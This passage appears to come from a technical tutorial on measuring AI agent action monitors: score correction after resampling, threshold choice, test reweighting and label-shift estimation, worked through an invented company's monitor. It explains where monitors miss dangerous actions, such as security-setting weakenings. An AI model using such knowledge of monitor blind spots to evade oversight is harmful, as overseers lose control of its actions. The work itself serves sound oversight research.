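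*SingGuard-NSFA* deliberately selects on both, so harmless look-alikes are far more common in its data than in real use. Its benchmark for agents' responses has 14,314 risky texts and 15,658 harmless ones. The largest model's fast classifier reaches 99.29% recall and 97.14% precision on this benchmark, which implies a false-alarm rate of about 2.7%. If only 1 in 1,000 responses were risky, the same recall and false-alarm rate would give a precision of about 3.6%. That is probably too pessimistic, because ordinary harmless responses should be easier to recognize as harmless than look-alikes. But nobody can say by how much, because the look-alikes are generated and so have no keep rate that connects them to real traffic.

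### The odds correction

The correction for selection by label is easiest to derive in odds, the number of dangerous actions per safe one. Take all the actions that look the same to the monitor, and suppose that real traffic contains 9 dangerous ones and 1,000 safe ones. The true odds are 9 to 1,000. If the engineers keep every dangerous action and 1 in 1,000 safe ones, the training data have 9 dangerous and 1 safe. A well-trained monitor will learn odds of 9 to 1 and give these actions a score of 0.9. In general, resampling multiplies the number of dangerous actions by their keep rate and the number of safe ones by theirs. Reversing that gives

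true odds = resampled odds × (keep rate of safe actions ÷ keep rate of dangerous actions)

To use it, convert the score *s* to odds, *s* ÷ (1 − *s*), multiply by the ratio of keep rates, and convert back by dividing the new odds by 1 plus the new odds. With the keep rates above, the ratio is 1 to 1,000:

| Score | Resampled odds | True odds | True probability of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1,000 | 0.1% |
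| 0.9 | 9 to 1 | 9 to 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.99 | 99 to 1 | 99 to 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.999 | 999 to 1 | 999 to 1,000 | 50% |

An action with a score of 0.99 is still about ten times as likely to be safe as dangerous. The table also shows that small differences near the top of the scale have large effects. Raising the score from 0.99 to 0.999 raises the true probability that the action is dangerous from 9% to 50%.

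Several fields arrived at this correction separately. Elkan stated it in terms of the old and new base rates. King and Zeng subtract a constant from the intercept of a logistic regression, which is equivalent because dividing odds by a number subtracts that number's logarithm from the log odds. For the invented company, the constant is ln 1,000, or about 6.9. King and Zeng report that epidemiologists usually credit Prentice and Pyke (1979), while economists credit Manski and Lerman (1977), who credited an unpublished comment by Daniel McFadden. Saerens and colleagues published the adjustment in 2002, together with a way to estimate an unknown new mix. Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and Bontempi, in *When is undersampling effective in unbalanced classification tasks?*, gave a formula for cases like credit card fraud, where builders keep all the fraud and a fraction β of the genuine payments. A true probability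 *p* becomes *p* ÷ (*p* + β(1 − *p*)). With *p* at 0.9% and β at 0.001, the formula gives back the score of 0.9.

The formula assumes that the dangerous examples in the training data are real. In *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, Liu (2026) tested it on data that included synthetic examples made with SMOTE, which blends existing examples of the rare class into new ones. The formula did not repair the scores, because the blended examples change what the rare class looks like as well as how common it is. Dangerous actions written by a language model probably cause the same problem. Recalibration did work for Liu. It uses labelled data kept out of training to convert scores into probabilities that match observed frequencies, and it cut the average gap between the two from 0.061 to 0.021. However, Liu tested only the original SMOTE, and a survey, *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), covers 36 variants.

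Dropping common cases did far more harm than SMOTE in Liu's experiments. On a dataset with 70 common cases for each rare one, dropping them raised the average gap from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu attributes this to the small training set, about 50 examples, because another sample of the same size did just as badly. But both samples were balanced and so had the same false base rate, which means the comparison can't separate the effect of sample size from the effect of the base rate.

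### Where to put the threshold

With a corrected probability, the company can choose its threshold by comparing the harm of a miss with the harm of a false alarm. Suppose it considers a miss as bad as 100 false alarms. Blocking is worthwhile when the expected harm of allowing the action (100 × its probability of being dangerous) exceeds the expected harm of blocking it (its probability of being safe). The two are equal when the odds of danger are 1 to 100, so the company should block anything with a true probability of danger above about 1%. On the resampled scale, those odds become 10 to 1, which is a score of 0.91.

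The cost of a miss here is how much worse it is to allow a dangerous action than to block it, and the cost of a false alarm is how much worse it is to block a safe action than to allow it. Elkan shows how easily people get such differences wrong, using a well-known set of costs for bank loans. Those costs assign 0 to refusing a bad customer and 1 to refusing a good one, although the bank's cash flow is the same in both cases.

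A default threshold also implies how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. *SingGuard-NSFA* uses a threshold of 0.5 unless the operator changes it. If the invented company applied that threshold to its uncorrected scores, it would block every action with a true probability of being dangerous above 0.1%, as though a miss were as bad as 1,000 false alarms. If it corrected the scores but kept the threshold at 0.5, it would treat a miss as no worse than a false alarm. It would then block only actions that were more likely dangerous than safe, and let many more dangerous actions through.

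However, the correction by itself doesn't change the miss rate. It multiplies all odds by the same number, so the actions stay in the same order. The actions that score above 0.91 before the correction are the same ones that score above 1% after it. At that threshold, the company's monitor blocks the same 4,806 actions and misses the same 190 on either scale. If engineers report that correcting the scores improved a monitor's miss rate, they have also moved the threshold.

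This applies to correcting a finished monitor. Training on resampled data, however, can change the order because the model learns from fewer examples. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues worked out when training this way helps and when it hurts.

The order of commands by risk also changes if different actions need different corrections. Suppose the company's training data, like its test set, included only one in ten of the commands that weaken security settings. For commands that change security settings, the ratio of keep rates is then 0.001 ÷ 0.1, or 1 to 100. A score of 0.9 means a 0.9% chance of danger for a command that deletes files but 8.3% for one that changes a security setting. A 1% chance of danger corresponds to a score of 0.91 for deletions and 0.5 for settings changes. If the company used 0.91 as the threshold for both, it would allow settings changes with up to a 9% chance of being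 dangerous. This could partly explain why its monitor misses 40% of the commands that weaken security settings but only 10% of dangerous deletions. Correcting the scores separately for each kind of command before applying the 1% threshold would catch more of the commands that weaken security settings, but also raise more false alarms.

### Reweighting the test result

Keep rates also repair the test result. Each action in the test set stands for itself and for the similar ones that the engineers dropped, so it gets a sampling weight of 1 divided by its keep rate:

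| Danger type | Kept | Weight | Misses in test | Weighted misses | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive deletion | 700 of 700 | 1 | 70 | 70 | 700 |
| Weakened security setting | 30 of 300 | 10 | 12 | 120 | 300 |
| All dangerous actions | 730 of 1,000 | | 82 | 190 | 1,000 |

The weighted miss rate is 190 out of 1,000, or 19%, the same as in deployment.

The new figure is much less certain than the old one. A single extra miss among the 30 weakenings would raise it by a whole percentage point. A formula by the statistician Leslie Kish gives a rough idea of the loss. It divides the square of the summed weights by the sum of the squared weights:

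1,000² ÷ (700 × 1² + 30 × 10²) = 1,000,000 ÷ 3,700 ≈ 270

By Kish's formula, the 730 test cases carry about as much information as 270 drawn at random from the original collection. The formula assumes that the weights are unrelated to the miss rates, but here the heavily weighted group also has the more uncertain rate. The 95% interval calculated earlier from the two groups' counts, 14% to 24%, accounts for this and corresponds to an effective sample size of about 200.

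The unweighted estimate of 11.2% has an interval from about 9% to 14%, which looks more precise but doesn't contain the true value. More testing with the same mix would narrow the interval around the wrong number.

If the 270 discarded weakenings still exist, the company should run the monitor on them. They are already labeled, and including them would narrow the interval to about 17% to 21%. Even with a limit of 730 cases, the engineers would have done better to sample both danger types at the same rate. With 511 deletions and 219 weakenings, the interval would run from about 16% to 22%.

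The weights work because the engineers chose the 30 weakenings at random. Suppose they had kept the 30 most severe instead, and the monitor found these easier and missed only 3. The weighted miss rate would be 10%, which is too low, because each of the 30 would stand for nine milder weakenings that it didn't resemble. Elkan warns that choosing training examples by a fixed rule also risks bias if the rule is related to some property of the examples.

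Weighting also restores only the mix of commands in the collection the engineers started from. The result matches deployment here because later traffic had the same mix. A real company would have to check whether this is true of its own data, or estimate the deployment mix separately.

### Unknown keep rates and missing kinds

Engineers often don't record keep rates. If the original log survives, they can calculate the rates by counting the actions of each kind in the log and in the dataset. Otherwise they may have to work with a range. Suppose the company knows only that it kept between 1 in 5 and 1 in 20 weakenings. The weighted miss rate is then between 15.3% and 23.8%, before allowing for sampling error. Even if the company has no idea of the keep rate, it knows the overall miss rate lies between the rates for the two danger types, which were 10% and 40% in the test.

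If the company knows only a range for the fraction of safe actions it kept, each score corresponds to a range of true probabilities. For example, if it kept between 1 in 500 and 1 in 2,000 safe actions, a score of 0.99 means a true probability between 4.7% and 16.5%, and the 1% threshold corresponds to a score between 0.83 and 0.95. Zelig, a statistics package that includes King and Zeng's corrections, accepts a lower and an upper bound for the true share of rare cases.

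Labelled data can sometimes be used to estimate the missing base rate. The documentation of calzone, a package for checking probabilities, demonstrates this on artificial data in which 33% of cases are positive. The scores came from a setting with a different mix, and the program searched for the base rate in that setting that would make the scores fit the labels best, which was 49.9%. This works if the scores are off only by a single constant. If builders also selected on features, the program will still return a number, but it won't be right for any particular kind of action.

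Weighting cannot correct for a kind of action whose keep rate was zero. If the engineers had dropped every weakening, the test would show a miss rate of 10% instead of the actual 19%, and they could not detect the error from the data. Even if they knew that weakenings make up 30% of dangerous actions, they could only place the overall miss rate between 7%, if the monitor caught every weakening, and 37%, if it missed them all.

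Zero keep rates are easy to overlook because they can result from sensible quality checks. StepGuard's generator discards any plan that doesn't have exactly one step marked as unsafe, so the data contains no plans in which an agent is meant to overstep twice. *SingGuard-NSFA* leaves out all risks that can't be recognised from a single message. It also drops benchmark texts on which fewer than four of seven labelling models agree. Those texts are likely to be hard for a monitor too, so dropping them probably lowers the measured miss rate.

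### Checking corrected scores when danger is rare

People usually check whether probabilities are right by grouping actions with similar scores and counting how many were dangerous. This is difficult after the correction because dangerous actions are so rare. A random sample of 10,000 of the invented company's actions would contain about 10 dangerous ones, but by chance the count could plausibly range from 4 to 17.

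Standard summary measures can also mislead. Liu's main measure sorts predictions into ten equal bands, from 0–10% up to 90–100%, and averages the gaps between predicted and observed frequencies. After the correction, every score up to 0.99 falls in the lowest band. A useless monitor that gave every action a 0.1% chance of danger would get a perfect result.

The scores are easier to check before they are corrected, on resampled data that the builders kept out of training, because that data contains many dangerous actions. About 90% of the actions with scores near 0.9 should be dangerous. If the uncorrected scores pass this check and the keep rates are right, the corrected scores must also be right for the traffic the data came from, because they are calculated only from the uncorrected scores and the keep rates.

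But a balanced dataset contains very few safe actions with high scores. The company's 999 remaining safe actions include only about four false alarms, so a false-alarm rate estimated from them has a 95% interval from about 0.16% to 1.0%, or roughly 1,600 to 10,000 false alarms a month in deployment. King and Zeng's advice to collect two to five common cases per rare one is meant for estimating how each feature affects the risk. It yields far too few safe actions to measure a false-alarm rate of 1 in 250. Builders who resample for training should keep a much larger set of safe actions for testing.

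If the uncorrected scores fail the check, the builders need to recalibrate. The usual method, Platt scaling, fits a logistic curve that converts scores into probabilities. *Using Platt's Scaling for Calibration After Undersampling* describes this method's limitations after builders have dropped common cases, and recommends fitting the curve to the log-odds of the scores instead of the scores themselves. This helps because the odds correction adds a constant to the log-odds, and Platt scaling can reproduce that shift exactly only when it is fitted to the log-odds.

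The company can also compare totals. The corrected probabilities of its 4,806 blocked actions should add up to about 810, the number of correct blocks that a full review would find. Those of the 995,194 allowed actions should add up to about 190, the number of misses. Estimating the miss rate from uncorrected scores alone, without labelling anything, would give far too high a figure. The average allowed action has a 0.019% chance of being dangerous, which corresponds to an uncorrected score of 0.16. If every allowed action had that score, the scores would add up to about 160,000 misses instead of 190.

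The estimated total of misses may look plausible and still be wrong, even with corrected scores, because it relies on the monitor's own probabilities for the actions it allowed. If the monitor wrongly treats a deletion as one the user agreed to, it gives the deletion a low score, and the miss adds almost nothing to the total. The company would have to label some of the allowed actions to find this problem, because reviewing the blocked ones wouldn't reveal it.

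## Adjusting for a different mix of actions with label-shift estimators

The invented company used sampling weights to get a miss rate for the mix of dangers in its labelled collection. Its agents' traffic is unlabelled and may have a different mix. But the company knows which actions the monitor blocked, and label-shift estimators use those blocks to infer the mix that probably produced them.

It is easy to assume that the miss rate rises when dangerous actions become more common. If all types of danger grow together, it doesn't: the monitor misses more actions, but out of proportionally more. The miss rate changes when some types grow relative to others:

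| Month | Deletions | Weakenings | Misses | Miss rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 700 | 300 | 190 | 19% | 16.9% |
| Twice as many of both | 1,400 | 600 | 380 | 19% | 28.9% |
| The two numbers swapped | 300 | 700 | 310 | 31% | 14.7% |

Doubling both types doubles the misses, and it raises precision because the number of false alarms hardly changes. Swapping the counts of the two types keeps the total at 1,000 but adds 12 percentage points to the miss rate, since the monitor is worse at catching weakenings. An estimator therefore has to recover the number of actions of each type, not just the base rate.

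### The label-shift assumption

Let *y* be an action's class, which is either safe or one of the danger types, and let *x* be everything the monitor sees, such as the command and the user's messages. Label shift means that

p(*x* | *y*) in deployment = p(*x* | *y*) in the test data, for every class *y*

while p(*y*), the share of each class, may differ. In other words, the deletions in traffic look like the deletions in the test data, and the same goes for weakenings and for safe actions.

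*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) derives the result that the estimators rely on. If the actions within each class look the same as before, the monitor blocks the same fraction of each class as before, because its output depends on the class only through *x*. The company's miss rates of 10% for deletions and 40% for weakenings then carry over to traffic. The paper's method also requires that every class in the traffic occurs in the labelled data and that the monitor responds differently enough to the different classes.

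The motivating example is pneumonia diagnosis. During an outbreak pneumonia becomes more common, but an X-ray of a patient with pneumonia looks the same as before, because the disease causes the symptoms. The usual alternative assumption is covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the probability of each label given the input stays fixed. That suits cases where the input determines the label.

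Agent actions arguably belong with the second kind of case. The command and what the user authorised together determine whether an action is dangerous. If a company gives its agents new work, they will issue new commands, and the new deletions may not resemble the old ones. The label-shift assumption is much easier to defend when people changed the proportions by sampling at random within each type, as the company's engineers did when they kept one weakening in ten.

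The safe actions in the test set must also resemble those in deployment, and in many test sets they don't. The harmless look-alikes in *SingGuard-NSFA*'s benchmark gave a false-alarm rate of about 2.7%, more than five times the overall rate at which the company's monitor blocks actions.

### Estimating the base rate from the block rate

With only two classes, safe and dangerous, the estimate takes one line of algebra. Blocks come from two sources, so

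block rate = recall × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate)

and solving for the base rate gives

base rate = (block rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (recall − false-alarm rate)

For the company, this is (0.4806% − 0.4%) ÷ (81% − 0.4%), or 0.1%, which is correct. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* explains that the formula fails if recall equals the false-alarm rate, because the monitor is then equally likely to block safe and dangerous actions.

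Epidemiologists name the correction after Rogan and Gladen, who presented it in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) and showed that the raw frequency of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is. It has recently become popular for correcting the verdicts of language models that grade other models. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for this, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) compares it with other methods, assuming that the grading model does better than random guessing.

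For an action monitor, the numerator is a small difference between two similar numbers, so a small error in either can change the estimated base rate considerably. Suppose the company measured its false-alarm rate on 10,000 safe actions, the number of tool calls behind Anthropic's 0.4%. The standard error of that rate is about 0.063 percentage points, which gives the estimated base rate a standard error of about 0.08 points. A 95% interval for the base rate would run from below zero to about 0.25%, or 2,500 dangerous actions a month. Errors in the recall matter far less. If the recall were 71% or 91% instead of 81%, the estimated base rate would be 0.114% or 0.089%, respectively.

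*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the denominator is small. The company's denominator, 0.806, is large enough to pass that check, but its estimate could still be nearly useless. To bring the standard error down to 0.01 points, the company would need about 610,000 safe actions. If it labelled that many actions from its own traffic, it would also find about 600 dangerous ones and could measure the miss rate directly.

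According to *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*, the confidence interval that Rogan and Gladen proposed is also known to perform poorly, because it relies on a normal approximation. Several common alternatives treat the recall and the false-alarm rate as known exactly, which would leave out the company's largest source of error. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the estimator's large-sample distribution when both rates are estimated.

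Simulation is another way to compute intervals. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction to 65,704 pairs of comments from scientific reviews, which a language model had classified as similar or not similar. Its intervals come from 10,000 simulation rounds, each of which redraws the papers and both of the model's error rates.

That judge had wrongly called 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs similar, a false-alarm rate of 3.2%. Whenever its overall rate of "similar" verdicts fell below 3.2%, the formula gave a negative answer, which the researchers replaced with zero. The company's estimate would also be negative if its 10,000 safe actions happened to include 49 false alarms instead of the expected 40, which would occur roughly one time in ten. Reporting zero would be misleading, because the monitor would still have caught 810 dangerous actions that month.

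*Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of agents that carry out transactions for customers, reports an extreme case in which an automated quality check flagged nothing in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. With a flag rate of zero, the formula returns zero or less whatever the check's recall. The study also notes that its own illustration of the correction mixes units. Its recall of about 20% was measured per pattern of defect, but the formula needs recall per turn of the conversation, the same unit as the flag rate.

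Even a precise base rate would not give the company its miss rate, because the formula takes recall as an input. If the company entered the 88.8% recall from its original test set, it would get a base rate of 0.091%, which is close to the truth, but its estimate of the miss rate would still be the 11.2% implied by that recall.

### Solving for the danger types

Suppose that the monitor also reports which danger it suspects whenever it blocks an action. The company has run it on all 700 deletions and all 300 weakenings in its collection, including the 270 weakenings that the engineers had dropped, and on a set of safe actions:

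| Actual class | Blocked as deletion | Blocked as weakening | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive deletion | 88% | 2% | 10% |
| Weakened security setting | 5% | 55% | 40% |
| Safe | 0.2% | 0.2% | 99.6% |

In a month of traffic, the monitor blocks 2,629 actions as deletions and 2,177 as weakenings. Let *D* be the true number of deletions and *W* the true number of weakenings, so that the other 1,000,000 − *D* − *W* actions are safe. If the rates in the table hold in deployment, then

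2,629 = 0.88*D* + 0.05*W* + 0.002 × (1,000,000 − *D* − *W*)

2,177 = 0.02*D* + 0.55*W* + 0.002 × (1,000,000 − *D* − *W*)

Subtracting 2,000 from both sides of each equation leaves

629 = 0.878*D* + 0.048*W*

177 = 0.018*D* + 0.548*W*

The only solution is *D* = 700 and *W* = 300. The company can apply its miss rate for each type to these counts, which gives 70 + 120 = 190 misses out of 1,000, or a deployed miss rate of 19%. It doesn't have to label any actions from its traffic to get this figure.

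Lipton and colleagues call this black box shift estimation, because it uses only the classifier's outputs. With any number of classes, the table of rates is a confusion matrix, and solving the equations means inverting it. The method works even if the classifier is biased or inaccurate, as long as the matrix has an inverse. They note that epidemiologists had published a similar estimator in 1966. They add a proof that the estimates converge to the truth as the data grow, and a bound on the error. The bound gets worse when the classifier confuses classes more or when the labelled data contain few examples of some class, which is a reason not to rely on a test set with only 30 weakenings.

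A simpler use of the method is to detect changes in the mix of actions. If the assumptions hold, the shares of the different outputs change only when the mix does. The company can compare this month's blocks of each kind with last month's and test whether the difference is larger than chance would produce.

Estimating the mix is harder than noticing that it has changed. With a safe set of 10,000 actions, the two false-alarm rates of 0.2% rest on just 20 false alarms each. Moving two of those from one kind to the other changes the answer completely:

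| False alarms of each kind (deletion, weakening) | Estimated deletions | Estimated weakenings | Estimated miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 20 | 700 | 300 | 19% |
| 18, 22 | 948 | −73, so 0 | 10% |
| 22, 18 | 452 | 673 | 28% |

The standard error of the miss rate from this source alone is about 18 percentage points. Reducing it to 2 points would take more than 800,000 safe actions. Kimura (2025) describes the general problem in *Graph–Smoothed Bayesian Black-Box Shift Estimator and Its Information Geometry*: each column of the matrix is often estimated from a few hundred examples at most, and inverting the matrix can turn small fluctuations into large errors, especially for rare classes.

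The company can avoid most of this by reviewing its 4,806 blocks. Once reviewers have confirmed 630 deletions and 180 weakenings among them, the company can leave the false alarms out of the calculation. The monitor catches 90% of deletions and 60% of weakenings, so there must have been 630 ÷ 0.9 = 700 deletions and 180 ÷ 0.6 = 300 weakenings. This still assumes that the catch rates are the same in deployment as on the test data. The main remaining uncertainty is in the miss rate for weakenings, which again puts the overall miss rate between about 17% and 21%. Since false alarms outnumber correct blocks by about five to one, reviewing the blocks is a better use of labels than extending the safe set.

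### Why allow-or-block output cannot identify the mix

Many monitors only allow or block. If the company's monitor didn't name the danger, the two equations would collapse into one:

806 = 0.896*D* + 0.596*W*

This has many solutions. The month's 4,806 blocks could come from 700 deletions and 300 weakenings, from 900 deletions alone, or from 1,352 weakenings alone. The miss rate could therefore be anything from 10% to 40%, the same range the company had before it looked at its traffic, and collecting more traffic would not narrow it.

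The exact condition, given in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (Garg, Wu and colleagues, 2020), is that the classes' output distributions must be linearly independent, which means that no class produces the same pattern of outputs as some combination of the others. Three classes cannot meet this condition when there are only two possible outputs. In the company's case, 300 weakenings produce about as many blocks as 200 deletions and 100 safe actions would.

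A monitor that gives a single danger score may avoid this problem if the company splits the scale into bands and treats each band as a separate output. If weakenings tend to score in the middle of the scale, deletions at the top and safe actions at the bottom, then no combination of deletions and safe actions can produce the same pattern of scores as weakenings. Lipton and colleagues suggest using probabilities in a similar way when a classifier's plain verdicts are not informative enough. *SingGuard-NSFA*'s separate classifiers already provide several outputs, whereas StepGuard's single verdict is not enough to estimate the mix.

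### Maximum likelihood and the EM algorithm

Sorting scores into bands throws away some information. Maximum likelihood can use every score, by looking for the mix that makes the observed traffic most probable. Saerens and colleagues, whose 2002 paper also contained the odds correction, found that mix with expectation-maximisation (EM), a procedure that improves a guess in repeated rounds. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, revived it for modern classifiers. It works like this:

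1. For each action in the traffic, get the monitor's probability for every class. Take the classes' shares in the labelled data as the first guess at the deployment mix.
2. Multiply each probability by the guessed share of that class divided by its share in the labelled data. Rescale each action's results so that they add up to 1.
3. Average the rescaled probabilities over all the traffic. The averages are the new guess.
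4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the guess stops changing.

Written as a formula, with *p* for the monitor's probability, *s* for the share in the labelled data and *q* for the current guess, step 2 is

new probability of class *i* = *p*ᵢ*q*ᵢ/*s*ᵢ ÷ (sum of *p*ⱼ*q*ⱼ/*s*ⱼ over all classes *j*)

This is the odds correction again, with a guess in place of the known keep rates.

Suppose the company's labelled data contain its 700 deletions, 300 weakenings and 1,000 safe actions. If all actions with the same output get the same probabilities, anything blocked as a deletion starts with a 97.3% chance of being one, because 616 of the 633 such blocks in the labelled data were deletions. EM then proceeds as follows:

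| Round | Estimated deletions | Estimated weakenings |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 350,000 | 150,000 |
| 1 | 61,465 | 102,741 |
| 2 | 9,334 | 48,785 |
| 5 | 1,017 | 6,771 |
| 10 | 658 | 1,638 |
| Limit | 700 | 300 |

The estimate falls quickly at first and then slows down, because most of the blocks are false alarms and each block gives little information about the mix. If the company stopped after ten rounds, it would report a miss rate of 31%. Getting close to 300 weakenings takes dozens more rounds. Alexandari and colleagues prove that the likelihood has no false peaks where EM could get stuck, so running more rounds is enough. A standard optimiser can also find the same peak.

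In this example, EM gives the same result as the two equations because it uses the same three outputs. Garg and colleagues show that black box shift estimation is roughly equivalent to maximum likelihood with very coarse probabilities, where every action with the same verdict has the same chance of belonging to each class. They attribute the method's larger errors to the information this loses. In their experiments on artificial data and standard image sets, maximum likelihood with finer probabilities had a mean squared error two to ten times lower than black box shift estimation, depending on the size of the shift.

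That advantage depends on calibration, meaning that the monitor's probabilities match the observed frequencies in the labelled data for all the classes at once. Garg and colleagues prove that EM finds the true mix, given enough data, if the probabilities are calibrated and the classes are distinguishable. In their two-class example, miscalibration causes an error proportional to the size of the shift. The shift is very large for a monitor, because perhaps half of the actions in the labelled data are dangerous, compared with 1 in 1,000 in traffic. If the final probabilities of danger for the company's allowed actions were too high by an average of a tenth of a percentage point, the estimate would include about 1,000 dangerous actions that never happened.

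Neural networks are often badly calibrated, and EM can do worse than black box shift estimation when it uses their raw outputs. Alexandari and colleagues found that the most popular fix, temperature scaling, wasn't enough. Temperature scaling divides all of a model's raw scores by one number, which makes the model less confident but leaves it biased towards some classes. They added a separate correction for each class. With two classes, the combined method is the same as Platt scaling. EM with the added correction beat black box shift estimation and a refined version of it on datasets of digits, everyday images and eye scans.

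They also recommend taking the starting shares from the monitor's average probabilities on labelled data held out from training, instead of counting the labels. If those probabilities are slightly too high or too low on average, using the label counts would make EM estimate a change of mix even when the traffic had the same mix as the labelled data.

### Ranges, contamination and changes within a type

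Much of the work since 2025 addresses weaknesses of these estimators, including how to quantify their uncertainty. Li, Han and Ma (2026), in *From Matrix Inversion to Constraints*, compute a range for each class's share of the traffic that is valid at any sample size. They put confidence intervals around every entry in the confusion matrix and around each output's share of the traffic. They then use linear programming to find the smallest and largest share of each class among all the mixes compatible with those intervals. On text, image and driving data, these ranges were consistently narrower than those from an earlier method, which carried the intervals through the matrix inversion.

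With such a range, the company could at least see how uncertain its estimate is. Twenty false alarms in 10,000 safe actions are compatible with a true false-alarm rate between about 0.13% and 0.31%. That uncertainty alone means there could have been anywhere from zero to about 1,600 weakenings in the month. Li and colleagues' intervals would be even wider, because they have to hold for all the entries at once.

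Kimura's Bayesian version of black box shift estimation addresses scarce data by linking classes on a similarity graph, so that estimates for a class with few examples also use data from similar classes. This might help a company with ten cases of disabled firewalls and ten of disabled audit logs. But the company would be assuming that the monitor responds similarly to both, which could be wrong for the type of action it knows least about.

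Traffic also contains some actions that fit none of the classes. Lecestre (2026), in *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification*, proves that maximum likelihood is robust to some of this contamination. The added error depends on how much of the data is contaminated, not on what the contamination looks like. This helps when the classes are of similar size. But if 1% of the company's traffic were contaminated, that would be 10,000 strange actions, ten times the number of dangerous ones, so a small error in the overall mix could still be large compared with a danger type's share.

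*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026) presents a method designed to depend less on calibration. It first counts the classes among the classifier's most confident predictions. It then goes through the rest in order of confidence, adjusting each prediction for the current count before adding its most likely class. The method consistently beat EM on MNIST and CIFAR-10, two image datasets with ten classes each. It is probably a poor fit for monitors, because it counts only the most likely class. If ten actions each have a 10% chance of being dangerous, one is dangerous on average, but the method would count all ten as safe.

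The label-shift assumption can also fail when the mix of cases within a class changes. Teisseyre and Mielniczuk (2025), in *A generalized approach to label shift*, give the example of a disease that affects 20% of younger people and 40% of older people. If the two groups are equally large and the rates change to 10% and 50%, the overall rate stays at 30% and label-shift methods detect no change. Their model lets the class shares change separately for each value of a chosen feature, such as age. They estimate these shares with EM. On artificial data and hospital records, the model classified cases more accurately than label-shift methods, especially when the overall rate had not changed.

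The same thing could happen to the company. Suppose half of its 300 weakenings are on servers, where the monitor misses 20%, and half are on laptops, where it misses 60%, which averages to the same 40% as before. If the next month has 50 on servers and 250 on laptops, the monitor misses 160 of the 300, or 53%. Its overall miss rate rises from 19% to 23%, even though there are still 700 deletions and 300 weakenings. The company could treat server and laptop weakenings as separate types, but it would then have fewer labelled examples of each.

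When some labels arrive from deployment, they can test a proposed correction. In *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections*, Choi (2026) starts with a score of 1 and, for each labelled case, multiplies it by the probability that the corrected model gave to the actual outcome, divided by the probability the original model gave. If the original model is right, the score has at most a 5% chance of ever passing 20, no matter how often anyone checks.

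The company could apply this to its confirmed blocks. Weakenings should make up 2.8% of them under its original test mix and 22.2% under the proposed mix. Each confirmed weakening multiplies the score by 8, and each confirmed deletion multiplies it by 0.8. If the proposed mix is right, the score should pass 20 after about ten confirmed blocks. The company has to choose the proposed mix before it sees those blocks. Passing the test would not show that 22.2% is the right figure, because the score would also eventually pass 20 if the true share were 15%. Choi recommends the usual estimators for measuring the size of a shift.

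### Language models that have no training mix

EM requires the mix of safe and dangerous actions that the monitor's probabilities are based on. A monitor that consists of a general language model and a written policy has no such mix, because nobody trained it on labelled actions in known proportions.

In *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026) studied models that receive a list of options and return a probability for each, including a commercial one called Jev. As a substitute for the starting mix, they used the model's average prediction over a set of development examples, which they call its implicit prior. This requires no labels. They then changed the class proportions in five public datasets by resampling and measured how far Jev's confidence was from its accuracy.

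EM with the implicit prior reduced that gap by 2.7 percentage points on financial news and 1.8 on hate speech, the two datasets where Jev was initially worst calibrated. It made no significant difference on the other three. Labelled examples helped much more. On hate speech, EM alone reduced the average gap from 27.1 to 25.4 points, while recalibrating on labelled examples before running EM reduced it to 7.1. These figures measure the quality of Jev's probabilities. In separate simulations, Iqbal and colleagues tested how well EM estimates the mix itself. With perfectly calibrated probabilities, its estimate was almost as accurate as counting the true classes in the sample. The estimate got worse as calibration did, but it stayed far closer to the true mix than with no correction.

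The study also found that Jev gave the correct answer a probability of exactly zero in 0.4% to 7% of test examples, depending on the dataset. EM only multiplies probabilities, so a class that starts at zero stays at zero. Jev returns its probabilities rounded to two decimals, which would turn the 0.019% chance of danger in the company's average allowed action into zero. EM's estimate of missed dangerous actions would then be close to zero.

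### When the miss rates themselves change

All of these methods take the miss rate for each danger type from the test data, so they can adjust the overall rate only for changes in the mix. They can't detect that the monitor has become worse at catching a particular type, for example because agents now phrase their commands differently.

Suppose the number of weakenings doubles to 600 while the monitor's catch rate for them halves, from 60% to 30%. The monitor still blocks 180 of them, split between the two kinds of block as before. The month's totals are within one block of 2,629 and 2,177, so black box shift estimation again returns 700 deletions, 300 weakenings and a miss rate of 19%. But the monitor has missed 490 of 1,300 dangerous actions, or 38%. Reviewing the blocks would not reveal the error, because reviewers would confirm the same 180 weakenings.

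The same condition applies to language models that grade other models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* notes that people can reuse a judge's measured error rates for a new model only if the judge makes errors at the same rates when grading that model. A company that upgrades its agents but keeps its monitor and its old error rates is likewise assuming that those rates haven't changed.

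The data can sometimes show that the assumption is wrong. A monitor with more outputs than there are classes produces more equations than unknowns, and if no mix comes close to satisfying them all, the assumption must be false. Li and colleagues saw a sign of this kind of failure when they used street scenes from Singapore as labelled data and scenes from Boston as the target. They built sets of possible labels meant to contain the right one 90% of the time, but the sets did so less often, even with the true class proportions. Their wider confidence regions kept the figure above 90%, but only because the extra width absorbed part of the error, and that protection shrinks as the sample grows. Checking whether any mix fits the equations would not detect the halved catch rate, because it reduces every kind of block by the same proportion, exactly as a smaller number of weakenings would.

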